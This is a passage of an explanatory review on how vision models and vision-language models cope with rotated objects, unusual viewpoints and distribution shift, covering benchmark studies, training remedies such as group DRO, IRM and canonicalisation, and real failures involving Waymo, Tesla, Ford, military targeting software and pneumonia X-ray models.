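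*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four chat products, which it calls Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, on eye charts of 61 letter Es, each pointing left, right, up or down. In fast mode, GPT was 97.0% accurate, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. With extended reasoning, Grok rose to 96.6% and Gemini to 64.4%, Claude barely changed, and GPT fell to 93.3%.

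In fast mode, Claude got every letter right on a chart of Es pointing down and every letter wrong on a chart of Es pointing up, mostly because it answered "down" for those too. Gemini usually answered "right". The products gave the same answer for every letter on 96 to 100% of the uniform charts, so asking twice and comparing answers would not have revealed the problem. The effect of giving Claude a written rule for working out the direction depended on how the researchers accessed it. The rule lowered accuracy by 8 or 9 points in the chat window, but through the programming interface, accuracy was 98.6% with the rule and 50.1% without it.

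A model can match a picture to a rotated copy either by comparing shapes or by recognising the same object in both. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. GPT-5.2 recognised 99.0% of rotated photographs, 84.8% of rotated sketches and 70.2% of rotated handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 85.3%, 73.2% and 55.1%, respectively. Both models almost never accepted a different photograph as a rotated copy.

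Qiu and colleagues argue that the models rely on recognising familiar content rather than on geometry. The difference between photographs and sketches supports this, as does their finding that models did better when asked whether two pictures show the same object. But familiarity can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5.2 recognised a smaller share of rotated letters in Times New Roman (53.4%) than in the handwritten scripts, even though Times New Roman must have been very common in its training data. Part of this gap arises because it answered "yes" more often for handwritten characters, including for about 19% of the pairs that didn't match.

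The open models in the study did far worse. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 0.5% of the rotated photographs, so it was answering "no" to nearly everything. Its overall accuracy was 50% because half of the pairs were different. The model seems to have failed to answer this particular question, which doesn't show that it can't name an upside-down dog.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, found an even sharper contrast between recognising and predicting. They asked nine open models how a short string of characters would read after a half-turn, as 86 becomes 98. Six of the models could read over 93% of the strings in either position when shown them. When given only the original, no model predicted more than 6.1% of the results correctly. The failure persisted when the researchers typed the string instead of showing a picture of it, so it isn't purely a problem of vision. The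 models were all fairly small, so the result may not hold for the leading ones.

Orientation can also affect answers to ordinary questions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models on multiple-choice questions about pictures altered in 49 ways. Flipping a picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 other alterations applied at full strength, such as heavy noise and fog. Some of that harm may be an artefact, because the researchers kept the original answers. If a question asks what is above the table, flipping the picture can change the right answer.

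A model that scores well at naming objects may still have internal features that change as an object turns. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, tested this by having models mark which pixels belong to an object. They stored features from labelled pictures at some camera angles, then labelled each patch of a new view using the 30 most similar stored patches. The score is the overlap between the marked and true regions, divided by the total area they cover.

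When the stored pictures all came from one angle and the new views were up to 90 degrees away, DINOv3, which trains on pictures without text, scored 0.773 at marking outlines. CLIP scored 0.701, and a small version of SigLIP 2 scored 0.481, although SigLIP 2's largest version is close to the top on ObjectNet. The small version scored only 0.564 even when the stored views were close to the new ones, so most of its weakness here is in marking outlines in general. The change of angle lowered its score by 0.08, compared with 0.04 for DINOv3.

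Shifman and Weiss found that moving a picture by a single pixel can still change the predictions of encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 in up to 40% of cases, according to Lilova and colleagues.

### The models of late 2026

Most of these results are for models that have since been replaced by stronger ones. *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for three of the leading models of late 2026 on computer-generated puzzles, several of which involve rotation. The models ran at their highest reasoning settings, without tools. Each cell in the table gives the figure for ordinary puzzles first, then the figure for harder or unfamiliar ones.

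| Puzzle | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the figure that shows a requested rotation of a flat pattern | 100% / 100% | 81.7% / 68.3% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
| Choose the view of a block structure from a given direction | 100% / 100% | 93.3% / 88.3% | 95.0% / 96.7% |
| Pick out a block structure after it has been rotated | 90.0% / 91.7% | 83.3% / 70.0% | 48.3% / 33.3% |

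Each score is based on only 60 puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's scores show that the difficulty with rotation found in earlier studies isn't a permanent limit of vision-language models. Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly perfect on flat patterns but much weaker on rotated block structures.

The puzzles are a narrow test of skill with rotation. Han and colleagues also trained three small models on the same types of puzzle. With their best method, the models scored 94 to 98% on the rotated block structures, about as high as GPT-6 Astra or higher, but only 1 to 2% on the flat patterns. Evidently a model can become very good at one kind of rotation puzzle without learning anything that helps it with another.

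None of these 2026 studies tests whether GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5 can name objects in unusual poses, and the models' puzzle scores are no substitute for such a test. In 2024, models from different companies scored between 45.8% and 97.7% on the same rotated objects, so Gemini 1.5's success and Claude 3's failure don't reliably predict how their successors would do.

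## Can training methods or network design prevent the failure?

Training methods and network design can prevent much of the failure when developers know in advance what will change. They may know the transformation, such as rotation, or the groups of pictures at risk, or they may have data from several sources. Methods that use this knowledge can raise accuracy by tens of percentage points on the problem they address, but usually do little for others. Methods meant to handle new conditions in general have rarely beaten ordinary training by much.

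### Altered copies of the training pictures

If objects will appear rotated within the picture, the simplest remedy is to rotate the training pictures at random and keep their labels. This is a form of data augmentation, or training on altered copies, and it takes little extra effort and works with any network. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) quotes results for a ResNet-50 trained this way on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network scored 80.2% on upright pictures and 74.1% on pictures turned by random multiples of 45 degrees.

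The developer has to choose the range of alterations beforehand, and a poor choice can lower accuracy for some classes. Classes with few pictures also benefit less, as Zhou and colleagues' experiment with rotated characters showed. Rotating a photograph also doesn't reveal parts of an object that the camera didn't capture, such as the underside of a bus.

### Training on the worst viewpoints

Rendered 3D models can supply the missing views. Alcorn and colleagues' attempt at this hardly helped with new objects, but they had only one model per class. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) used ten models for each of 100 ImageNet classes, nine for training and one for testing. They also chose the views on which the classifier did worst:

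1. For each object, fit a neural radiance field, a model that can draw the object from any camera position.
2. Search for camera positions where the classifier's loss is high.
3. Train the classifier on pictures from those positions, mixed with ordinary photographs in a ratio of 1 to 32.
4. Repeat the search as the classifier improves.

In symbols, the method looks for network weights W that minimise

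Σ over objects of max over p of [average loss of W on views drawn from p + λ · (spread of p)],

where p is a probability distribution over camera positions. The λ term rewards a wide spread, so that the classifier doesn't just learn a few bad views. The table gives results for a ResNet-50, in percent. The rendered views are ones that the search picked to cause errors.

| Added to the training photographs | Ordinary photographs | Worst-case rendered views |
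|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 9.0 |
| Rendered views typical of ImageNet | 85.8 | 19.3 |
| Random rendered views | 85.8 | 33.5 |
| Worst-case rendered views | 85.7 | 59.6 |

Choosing the worst views worked much better than choosing random ones, and accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't fall. But little of the gain carried over to real objects. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet and from 64.7% to 66.0% on frames from Common Objects in 3D. ObjectNet is difficult for reasons other than viewpoint, and 900 synthetic objects may not look enough like real ones. Ruan and colleagues also collected their source pictures from the upper hemisphere around each object, so the training views probably included few undersides.

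The method needs several 3D models per class and a search that runs throughout training. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers updated the search for only one object per class in each pass through the data.

### Building rotation into the network

An ordinary convolutional layer has no link between a filter for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) added that link. Their layer applies each filter in four orientations, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, using the same weights for all four. For a picture f and a filter ψ, the response is

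response(g) = Σ f(y) · ψ(g⁻¹y), summing over the pixels y.

Here g is a shift combined with one of the four rotations, and g⁻¹ undoes it. An ordinary convolution uses the same formula with shifts only.

Suppose the four copies of an edge filter give responses of 5, 1, 0 and 1 at some point in an upright picture. If the picture is turned by 90 degrees, the responses at the corresponding point shift by one place to 1, 5, 1 and 0. The layer is therefore equivariant to quarter-turns. Filters in later layers take account of both position and orientation, so they can detect, for example, a horizontal edge above a vertical one in any of the four rotations. At the end, the network takes the largest of the four responses, which is the same for all four rotations of the picture.

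Cohen and Welling tested this design on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. Its error rate was 2.28%, compared with 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network with about the same number of weights. A version that took the maximum over rotations after every layer had an error rate of 3.21%, because it discarded each part's orientation before later layers could compare it with the orientations of other parts.

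Adding mirror images to the four rotations also helped on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which objects are usually upright. The error rate of a 44-layer network fell from 9.45% to 6.46%. When both versions of the network also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, the improvement was smaller, from 5.61% to 4.94%.

The main drawback is extra computation. The researchers halved the number of filters to keep the number of weights constant. Each remaining filter produces four maps, so a layer receives and produces twice as many maps, which requires about four times as many multiplications.

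A network that applies its filters at four rotations handles only quarter-turns exactly. It still has to learn from data how to handle an object tilted by 45 degrees. Rotation in depth is a more basic obstacle because it brings new surfaces into view. Rotating a filter can match pixels that have moved, but it can't supply a surface that was hidden before.

This design suits pictures that have no natural upright position. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies it to microscope images, where the orientation of the tissue on the slide is arbitrary. The design is less suitable where orientation carries meaning. For example, if a 9 has the same shape as an upside-down 6, a network that gives the same answer for all four rotations can't tell the two digits apart.

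### When the risky groups are known

Background failures need a different approach because the set of possible backgrounds has no simple mathematical description. Developers may still know which combinations of object and background are rare. The standard test for methods that use this knowledge is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind have the matching background:

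| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all 4,795 pictures, so the 56 waterbirds on land hardly affect it. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss on group g),

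where θ stands for the network's weights. The algorithm gives each group an importance q and updates it during training. After a picture from group g, it multiplies that group's importance by e^(η · loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the values to add up to one. It then adjusts the network by a step proportional to q. For example, take two groups with equal importance, losses of 0.2 and 2.0, and η = 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates for each group would change the importances from 50% each to 14% and 86%.

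Another approach takes less computation and replaces only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* fits the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. The table compares the accuracy of these methods on Waterbirds, in percent. The average weights each group by its share of the training set.

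| Method | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Sampling each group equally often | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| Ordinary training (*Last Layer Re-Training*) | 98.1 | 74.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2 | 92.9 |

The two results for ordinary training differ by 11 points on the worst group, so the 1.5-point lead of last-layer retraining over group DRO means little. Both methods lose about 4 points of average accuracy, which is a real drawback if images in the field resemble the training set.

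Group DRO can fail if the network is large enough to memorise its training pictures. Every group's loss then falls to almost zero, so the worst group's loss no longer guides the training. With standard settings, a network trained with group DRO classified every Waterbirds training picture correctly but only 76.9% of the worst group's test pictures. On a dataset of celebrity faces, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, no better than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty on large weights. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ordinary training. The penalty keeps the network from fitting every training picture, and ordinary training puts the resulting errors in the smallest group.

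Last-layer retraining relies on the network having already learned the core features, as it had on Waterbirds. A network trained with no mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when the test pictures had grey backgrounds. Once the network has computed the pictures' features, retraining the last layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even with more than a million pictures.

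Retraining only the last layer doesn't always work well. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

Someone also has to identify the groups and label them, though the labels don't have to be perfect. On the celebrity faces, the task was to recognise hair colour, and the spurious clue was the person's sex. When the researchers used lipstick as a substitute for sex and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty.

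Group DRO protects against changes in how common the groups are, since the average loss over any mixture of groups can't exceed the loss of the worst one, but it doesn't protect against changes within a group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in Waterbirds' minority group, most existing methods became notably less accurate on their worst group. In a similar test with coloured digits, last-layer retraining did much worse than before. The paper's method, which allows for changes within each group during training, held up better. High scores on the original Waterbirds test are therefore weak evidence that a method will cope with a new species on a familiar background, let alone an entirely new background.

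### Looking for what stays the same

Developers who can't name the spurious feature may still have pictures from several hospitals, cameras or countries. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method, IRM, that uses the differences between such sources, called environments. IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

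In the cows and camels example, suppose that shape identifies the animal correctly 90% of the time in each of two countries. The background matches the animal in 80% of the pictures from the first country and 90% from the second. The best weight for shape is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 in both countries, but the best weight for the background is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 in the first and 2.20 in the second. Because the best weight for the background varies, IRM should discard the background and keep shape. The developer would lose this difference between countries by pooling and shuffling the pictures.

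The ideal version of IRM is hard to compute, so the practical version adds a penalty to ordinary training:

minimise Σ over environments e of [R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)²].

Φ is the network's output, R_e is its average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the output. If the network is too confident in one environment, shrinking its output would reduce the loss there, so the slope of the loss with respect to w isn't zero. The penalty is zero only if rescaling the output wouldn't reduce the loss in any environment.

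Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, which has handwritten digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They gave a quarter of the digits the wrong label, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%.

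Group DRO would not solve this problem if the groups were the two training environments. Colour is a better clue than shape in both, so a rule based on colour has lower error even in the worse environment. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a solution that minimises the worst environment's error also satisfies the basic condition for minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. Reweighting the environments therefore doesn't remove the advantage of a misleading clue that they all share.

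IRM needs environments that differ in useful ways, so two random halves of one dataset are not enough. The proof that IRM's solution carries over to new environments covers only linear models, and it requires more environments as the number of input features grows. Two environments were enough for the digits, but *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple problem with two yes-or-no clues where the practical version of IRM finds a worse rule than ordinary training.

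### Why ordinary training was hard to beat

IRM was one of many methods intended to improve accuracy in unseen environments, and their developers had tested them under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven datasets, using a common set of tests called DomainBed. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best published results on all seven. Using WILDS, Koh and colleagues similarly found that existing methods left a performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

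Even IRM's success on coloured digits was fragile. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports DomainBed results for the environment where the colours are reversed. IRM scored 21.5% there, compared with 21.1% for ordinary training and 21.2% for group DRO. The paper's own method scored 59.9%, but the spurious feature in this problem is unusually simple.

One possible reason for IRM's drop from 66.9% is the choice of settings, such as the size of λ. Developers have to choose these settings without seeing the test environment. On familiar data, the IRM network scored 70.8% and the network that relied on colour scored 87.4%, so a developer who used those scores to choose would reject the better network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

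A practical rule is to leave out one environment at a time, train on the others, and keep the settings that do best on the environments left out. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) recommends combining this with ordinary training that limits the network's complexity. It suggests that the specialised methods succeed or fail mostly because of how well they balance fitting the data against keeping the network simple.

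Ordinary training is hard to beat, but it still makes many errors. Its average accuracy over the seven DomainBed datasets was 66.6%. It scored 98.0% on rotated digits but only 46.1% on a set drawn from Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures.

### Turning the picture before classifying it

Some methods work after training, using only the new pictures. The simplest is test-time augmentation, which classifies several altered copies of a picture and averages the answers. Test-time adaptation adjusts the network on unlabelled pictures from the field, for example by making its answers more confident, which can reinforce errors if those answers are wrong.

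Singhal and colleagues take a different approach called canonicalisation, which turns an unusual picture into a more typical one before classifying it. For rotation within the picture, their method has three steps:

1. Make eight copies of the picture, rotated in steps of 45 degrees.
2. Score how typical each copy looks to a model trained on web pictures.
3. Pass the most typical copy to the classifier.

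For this task, the score is the average of CLIP's class scores minus half the highest one. It is low when one class stands out, and the method picks the copy with the lowest score. A picture and a rotated version of it produce the same eight copies, apart from corners lost in cropping, so the method picks the same copy for both and the classifier gives the same answer. That answer can still be wrong if the chosen copy isn't upright or looks unfamiliar to the classifier.

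The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with and without this step. None of the three classifiers had any extra training.

| Classifier | Upright, without | Upright, with | Rotated, without | Rotated, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 62.4 |
| Vision transformer | 79.4 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 73.9 |

The step helps with rotated pictures but harms upright ones, because it sometimes turns them the wrong way. For ResNet-50, it raises accuracy by 13.4 points on rotated pictures and lowers it by 8.9 on upright ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of the pictures are rotated (8.9 / (8.9 + 13.4)). For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%. Checking whether each picture is upright, and skipping the step if it is, would lower these thresholds. In a preliminary test, Singhal and colleagues could tell upright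 pictures from rotated ones with 95% accuracy.

In the 2025 results, canonicalisation was 0.6 to 8.1 points more accurate on rotated pictures than training on rotated copies, across three datasets of small photographs and two types of network. However, the two sets of networks being compared were trained differently. In a small experiment with a single network design, accuracy on rotated pictures was 72.0% with training on rotated copies, 72.1% with canonicalisation and 73.2% with both.

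For rotation in depth, the method uses TRELLIS, a generative model that builds a 3D object from a single picture. The method then renders the object from 60 directions and picks the most typical view. On the hardest views of a large set of 3D models, accuracy rose from 12% to 62%. TRELLIS has to generate the surfaces that the picture doesn't show, so the result depends on how accurate those surfaces are.

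The gains on real video frames look just as large, but most of them probably don't come from finding a better view. Singhal and colleagues selected frames for which the classifier had given the correct class a probability below 0.3. Accuracy on these frames was 5.7% without the method and 49.5% with it, but rotating each frame in its own plane by a random angle gave 38.8%. When researchers select pictures because a classifier fails on them, almost any change will correct some of the errors. The 10.7-point difference between random rotation and the full method is a fairer estimate of what the search adds.

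Choosing among eight rotations takes about eight times as much computation as classifying the picture once. In these tests, it took about half a second per picture. The 3D version took 13.3 seconds, which is far too slow for a moving car. The developer also has to specify which kind of change to undo, because the method can't yet detect whether a picture is rotated, badly lit or both.

### Remedies and stronger models

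Using a stronger model can improve accuracy more than applying a remedy to a weaker one. CLIP with no correction scored 67.0% on the rotated ImageNet pictures, more than ResNet-50 did with canonicalisation. On ObjectNet, training on worst-case viewpoints added 1.5 points, while larger models with more varied training data have raised accuracy by tens of points since 2019.

Broad training and specific remedies can also be combined. Canonicalisation added 6.9 points to CLIP's accuracy on rotated pictures, about half of what it added to ResNet-50's. For most uses, the best approach is therefore to start with a broadly trained model, then apply a specific remedy for any weakness that remains. If the weakness is a known background, retraining the last layer is a good first step because it takes little computing. For in-plane rotation, canonicalisation or a rotation-equivariant network may help.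 Views from underneath are harder to fix, and the most direct remedy is still to collect pictures of them. The comparisons described here used ResNets, vision transformers and CLIP, so they don't show how much any of these methods would add to the leading models of late 2026.

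## What has happened when such systems met unfamiliar conditions in use?

Vision systems have failed in unfamiliar conditions on roads, in military trials and in hospitals, but the records rarely show why. To attribute a failure to distribution shift, an investigator has to know what the training data contained, how the system interpreted the scene, and whether it would have handled a more ordinary version correctly. Companies seldom disclose what is in their training data, and cars often record too little about how the system interpreted the scene. The strongest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers could rerun systems on stored X-rays to compare their performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

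Failures in driving systems are also harder to diagnose because the software does more than classify. It finds and names objects, predicts where each will move, and chooses a path. A mistake at any of these steps can cause the same collision.

### The pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards along the center turn lane, with the pickup angled into the traffic lane on the right. A driverless Waymo taxi came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

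In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a form for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo describes a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle is steered well to one side. On a pickup towed backwards, that is the front axle. Because its wheels were turned, the pickup kept rolling off to the side instead of following the tow truck. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

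Neither account suggests that the software misnamed the pickup or failed to detect it. The pickup's orientation mattered because it made its path hard to predict. Waymo called such a configuration exceptionally rare, so its training data probably had few or no examples. Distribution shift is therefore a plausible explanation, but it is not established, since the company left the form's space for the cause blank.

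The second collision shows how vehicles running the same software can repeat a mistake. Waymo listed 444 vehicles with the affected software, and any of them might have made the same one. If a human driver misjudges an unusual vehicle, the next driver may well judge it correctly. Copies of one program lack that protection, so a rare situation that lasts for several minutes can cause several crashes.

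### The overturned truck in Taiwan

On 1 June 2020, a Tesla crashed through the roof of a truck lying on its side on a Taiwanese motorway. According to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*, the Tesla's driver told police that the car was travelling at about 110 km/h on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and that he braked as soon as he saw the truck. In a video of the crash, the truck's driver is standing 25 to 30 metres behind it to warn traffic, and smoke comes off the Tesla's tyres as the car reaches him. At 110 km/h, a car covers that distance in about a second.

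The crash resembles the experiments with overturned vehicles, but the press reports give no technical cause. A program assigned it the label "Lack of capability or robustness" in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 218*. The network may not have recognised a truck from above. It's also possible that the car detected an obstacle and didn't brake because the obstacle wasn't moving, or that Autopilot was off.

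In two later crashes, cars using a driver-assistance system hit upright cars from behind, the view of a car that drivers see most. Both were Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. They drove into stationary cars at night in early 2024, at 74.7 mph in San Antonio and 72.4 mph in Philadelphia, and three people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

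In Philadelphia, the camera system detected no threat. The software that combines camera and radar data detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, when the Ford was about 40 to 50 feet away, but its confidence was too low to trigger braking. Ford had also designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. We can't tell from this how Tesla's system worked in 2020, but 110 km/h is about 68 mph, and a similar design choice could produce a crash like the one in Taiwan.

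The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, motorway speed and darkness was probably beyond what the Fords' collision-avoidance systems could handle. The Mach-E had done well in the standard tests, but the US government's test of automatic braking for a stopped car went up to 25 mph, and the European one to about 50 mph. The results therefore didn't show how well the car would brake at the much higher speeds of the two crashes.

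The NTSB found that the operating conditions went beyond the test conditions, but it didn't examine the training data. It put most of the blame on the drivers. One was looking at a navigation screen, and the other was drunk and probably using a phone.

### Glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, of cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that requires a driver's supervision. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD didn't detect the poor visibility, or didn't warn the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of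 a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

It isn't clear that distribution shift caused these failures. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, so Tesla's training data may well have included them. Glare can also hide the car ahead from the camera, and no amount of training will let a camera-only system find a car that doesn't show up in the picture. The failure to detect the degraded view is closer to the problem of confidence that stays high when accuracy falls.

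Tesla estimated that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was still investigating in July and had not ruled that the cars were defective. There may have been more than nine such crashes. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them consistently.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's freeway trips are a clearer example of a new setting. The company launched them in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

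In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo wrote that its Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it wrote that the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo didn't state in the report whether or how the signs and zones differed from those in the training data.

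By the end of June, Waymo had installed new software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. In November, three of its taxis entered another closed construction area, on US Route 101 south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, pointing out that the incidents had recurred after the company's corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

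Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the remedy for closed lanes was unfinished on 20 November and that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions.

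Waymo hasn't published enough to show why the problem recurred. The software may have learned to handle the construction zones in its new training data but not others, much as Alcorn and colleagues' network learned 30 particular objects. A bad rule for choosing between hazards would explain it just as well.

In two other recalls, the perception software seems to have worked and a later step failed, though an outsider could easily have blamed perception. In April 2026, an empty Waymo entered a flooded road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that it detected the flood, slowed down and drove on. Waymos have also passed school buses with their red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses, which could make a car that had already yielded set off again too soon.

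These incidents don't show how often such systems fail. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its total crashes rose as its fleet grew. A system that is safe on average can still fail repeatedly in one uncommon setting.

### A missile detector and a new viewpoint

The military case closest to the experiments on pose is a US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the test in 2021, as the news site Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time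 but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

Simpson blamed the training data. This is the only one of the driving and military cases in which an official responsible for the system attributed the failure directly to distribution shift. The change of viewpoint amounts to an out-of-plane rotation, but the sensor and the number of missiles also changed, and nobody has published results for each change alone. Simpson also didn't give the number of pictures or the exact score under the original conditions, or define accuracy. With several missiles in view, a program's score could fall because it missed some of them as well as because it named them wrongly.

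The confidence figure is at least as worrying as the accuracy, because an analyst who trusted the program whenever its confidence was at least 90% would have accepted many wrong answers. Collecting better data is also harder for the military than for a car company, because it is difficult to get pictures of another country's missiles from every angle. The Air Force could generate artificial pictures, but it would then have to check that the results also hold for real missiles.

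According to Defense One, the program's 25% accuracy was a test result, although a 2026 article in Air Force Times describes it as accuracy "in real conditions". There is no report that anyone used the program to choose targets.

### Project Maven in bad weather

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main effort to find military objects in images from satellites and drones. Its current form, the Maven Smart System, combines these images with radar and other intelligence. The latest public accuracy figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%.

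The figures show that conditions matter a great deal, but not how much of the drop is due to unfamiliarity. Cloud and haze hide objects from people too, and the published data include no score for analysts in the same conditions. If analysts also fell to 40%, most of Maven's drop would come from pictures that contain too little information, but if they stayed near 84%, most of it would come from the software. The Pentagon has kept developing Maven since 2024, so the figures may no longer describe it.

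Opponents can create unfamiliar conditions deliberately. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. Camouflage is an especially difficult change for a classifier to handle because opponents can keep altering it in response to what the classifier has learned.

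People have also suspected AI in a strike where the available evidence points to outdated records rather than a classifier's error. On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Former military officials blamed outdated records compiled by people, which did not show that a school now stood on what was once part of a military compound. The Pentagon had not officially explained the strike when the article appeared.

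### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Unlike the road and military cases, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) provides a controlled comparison. The study used about 158,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's patient network. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

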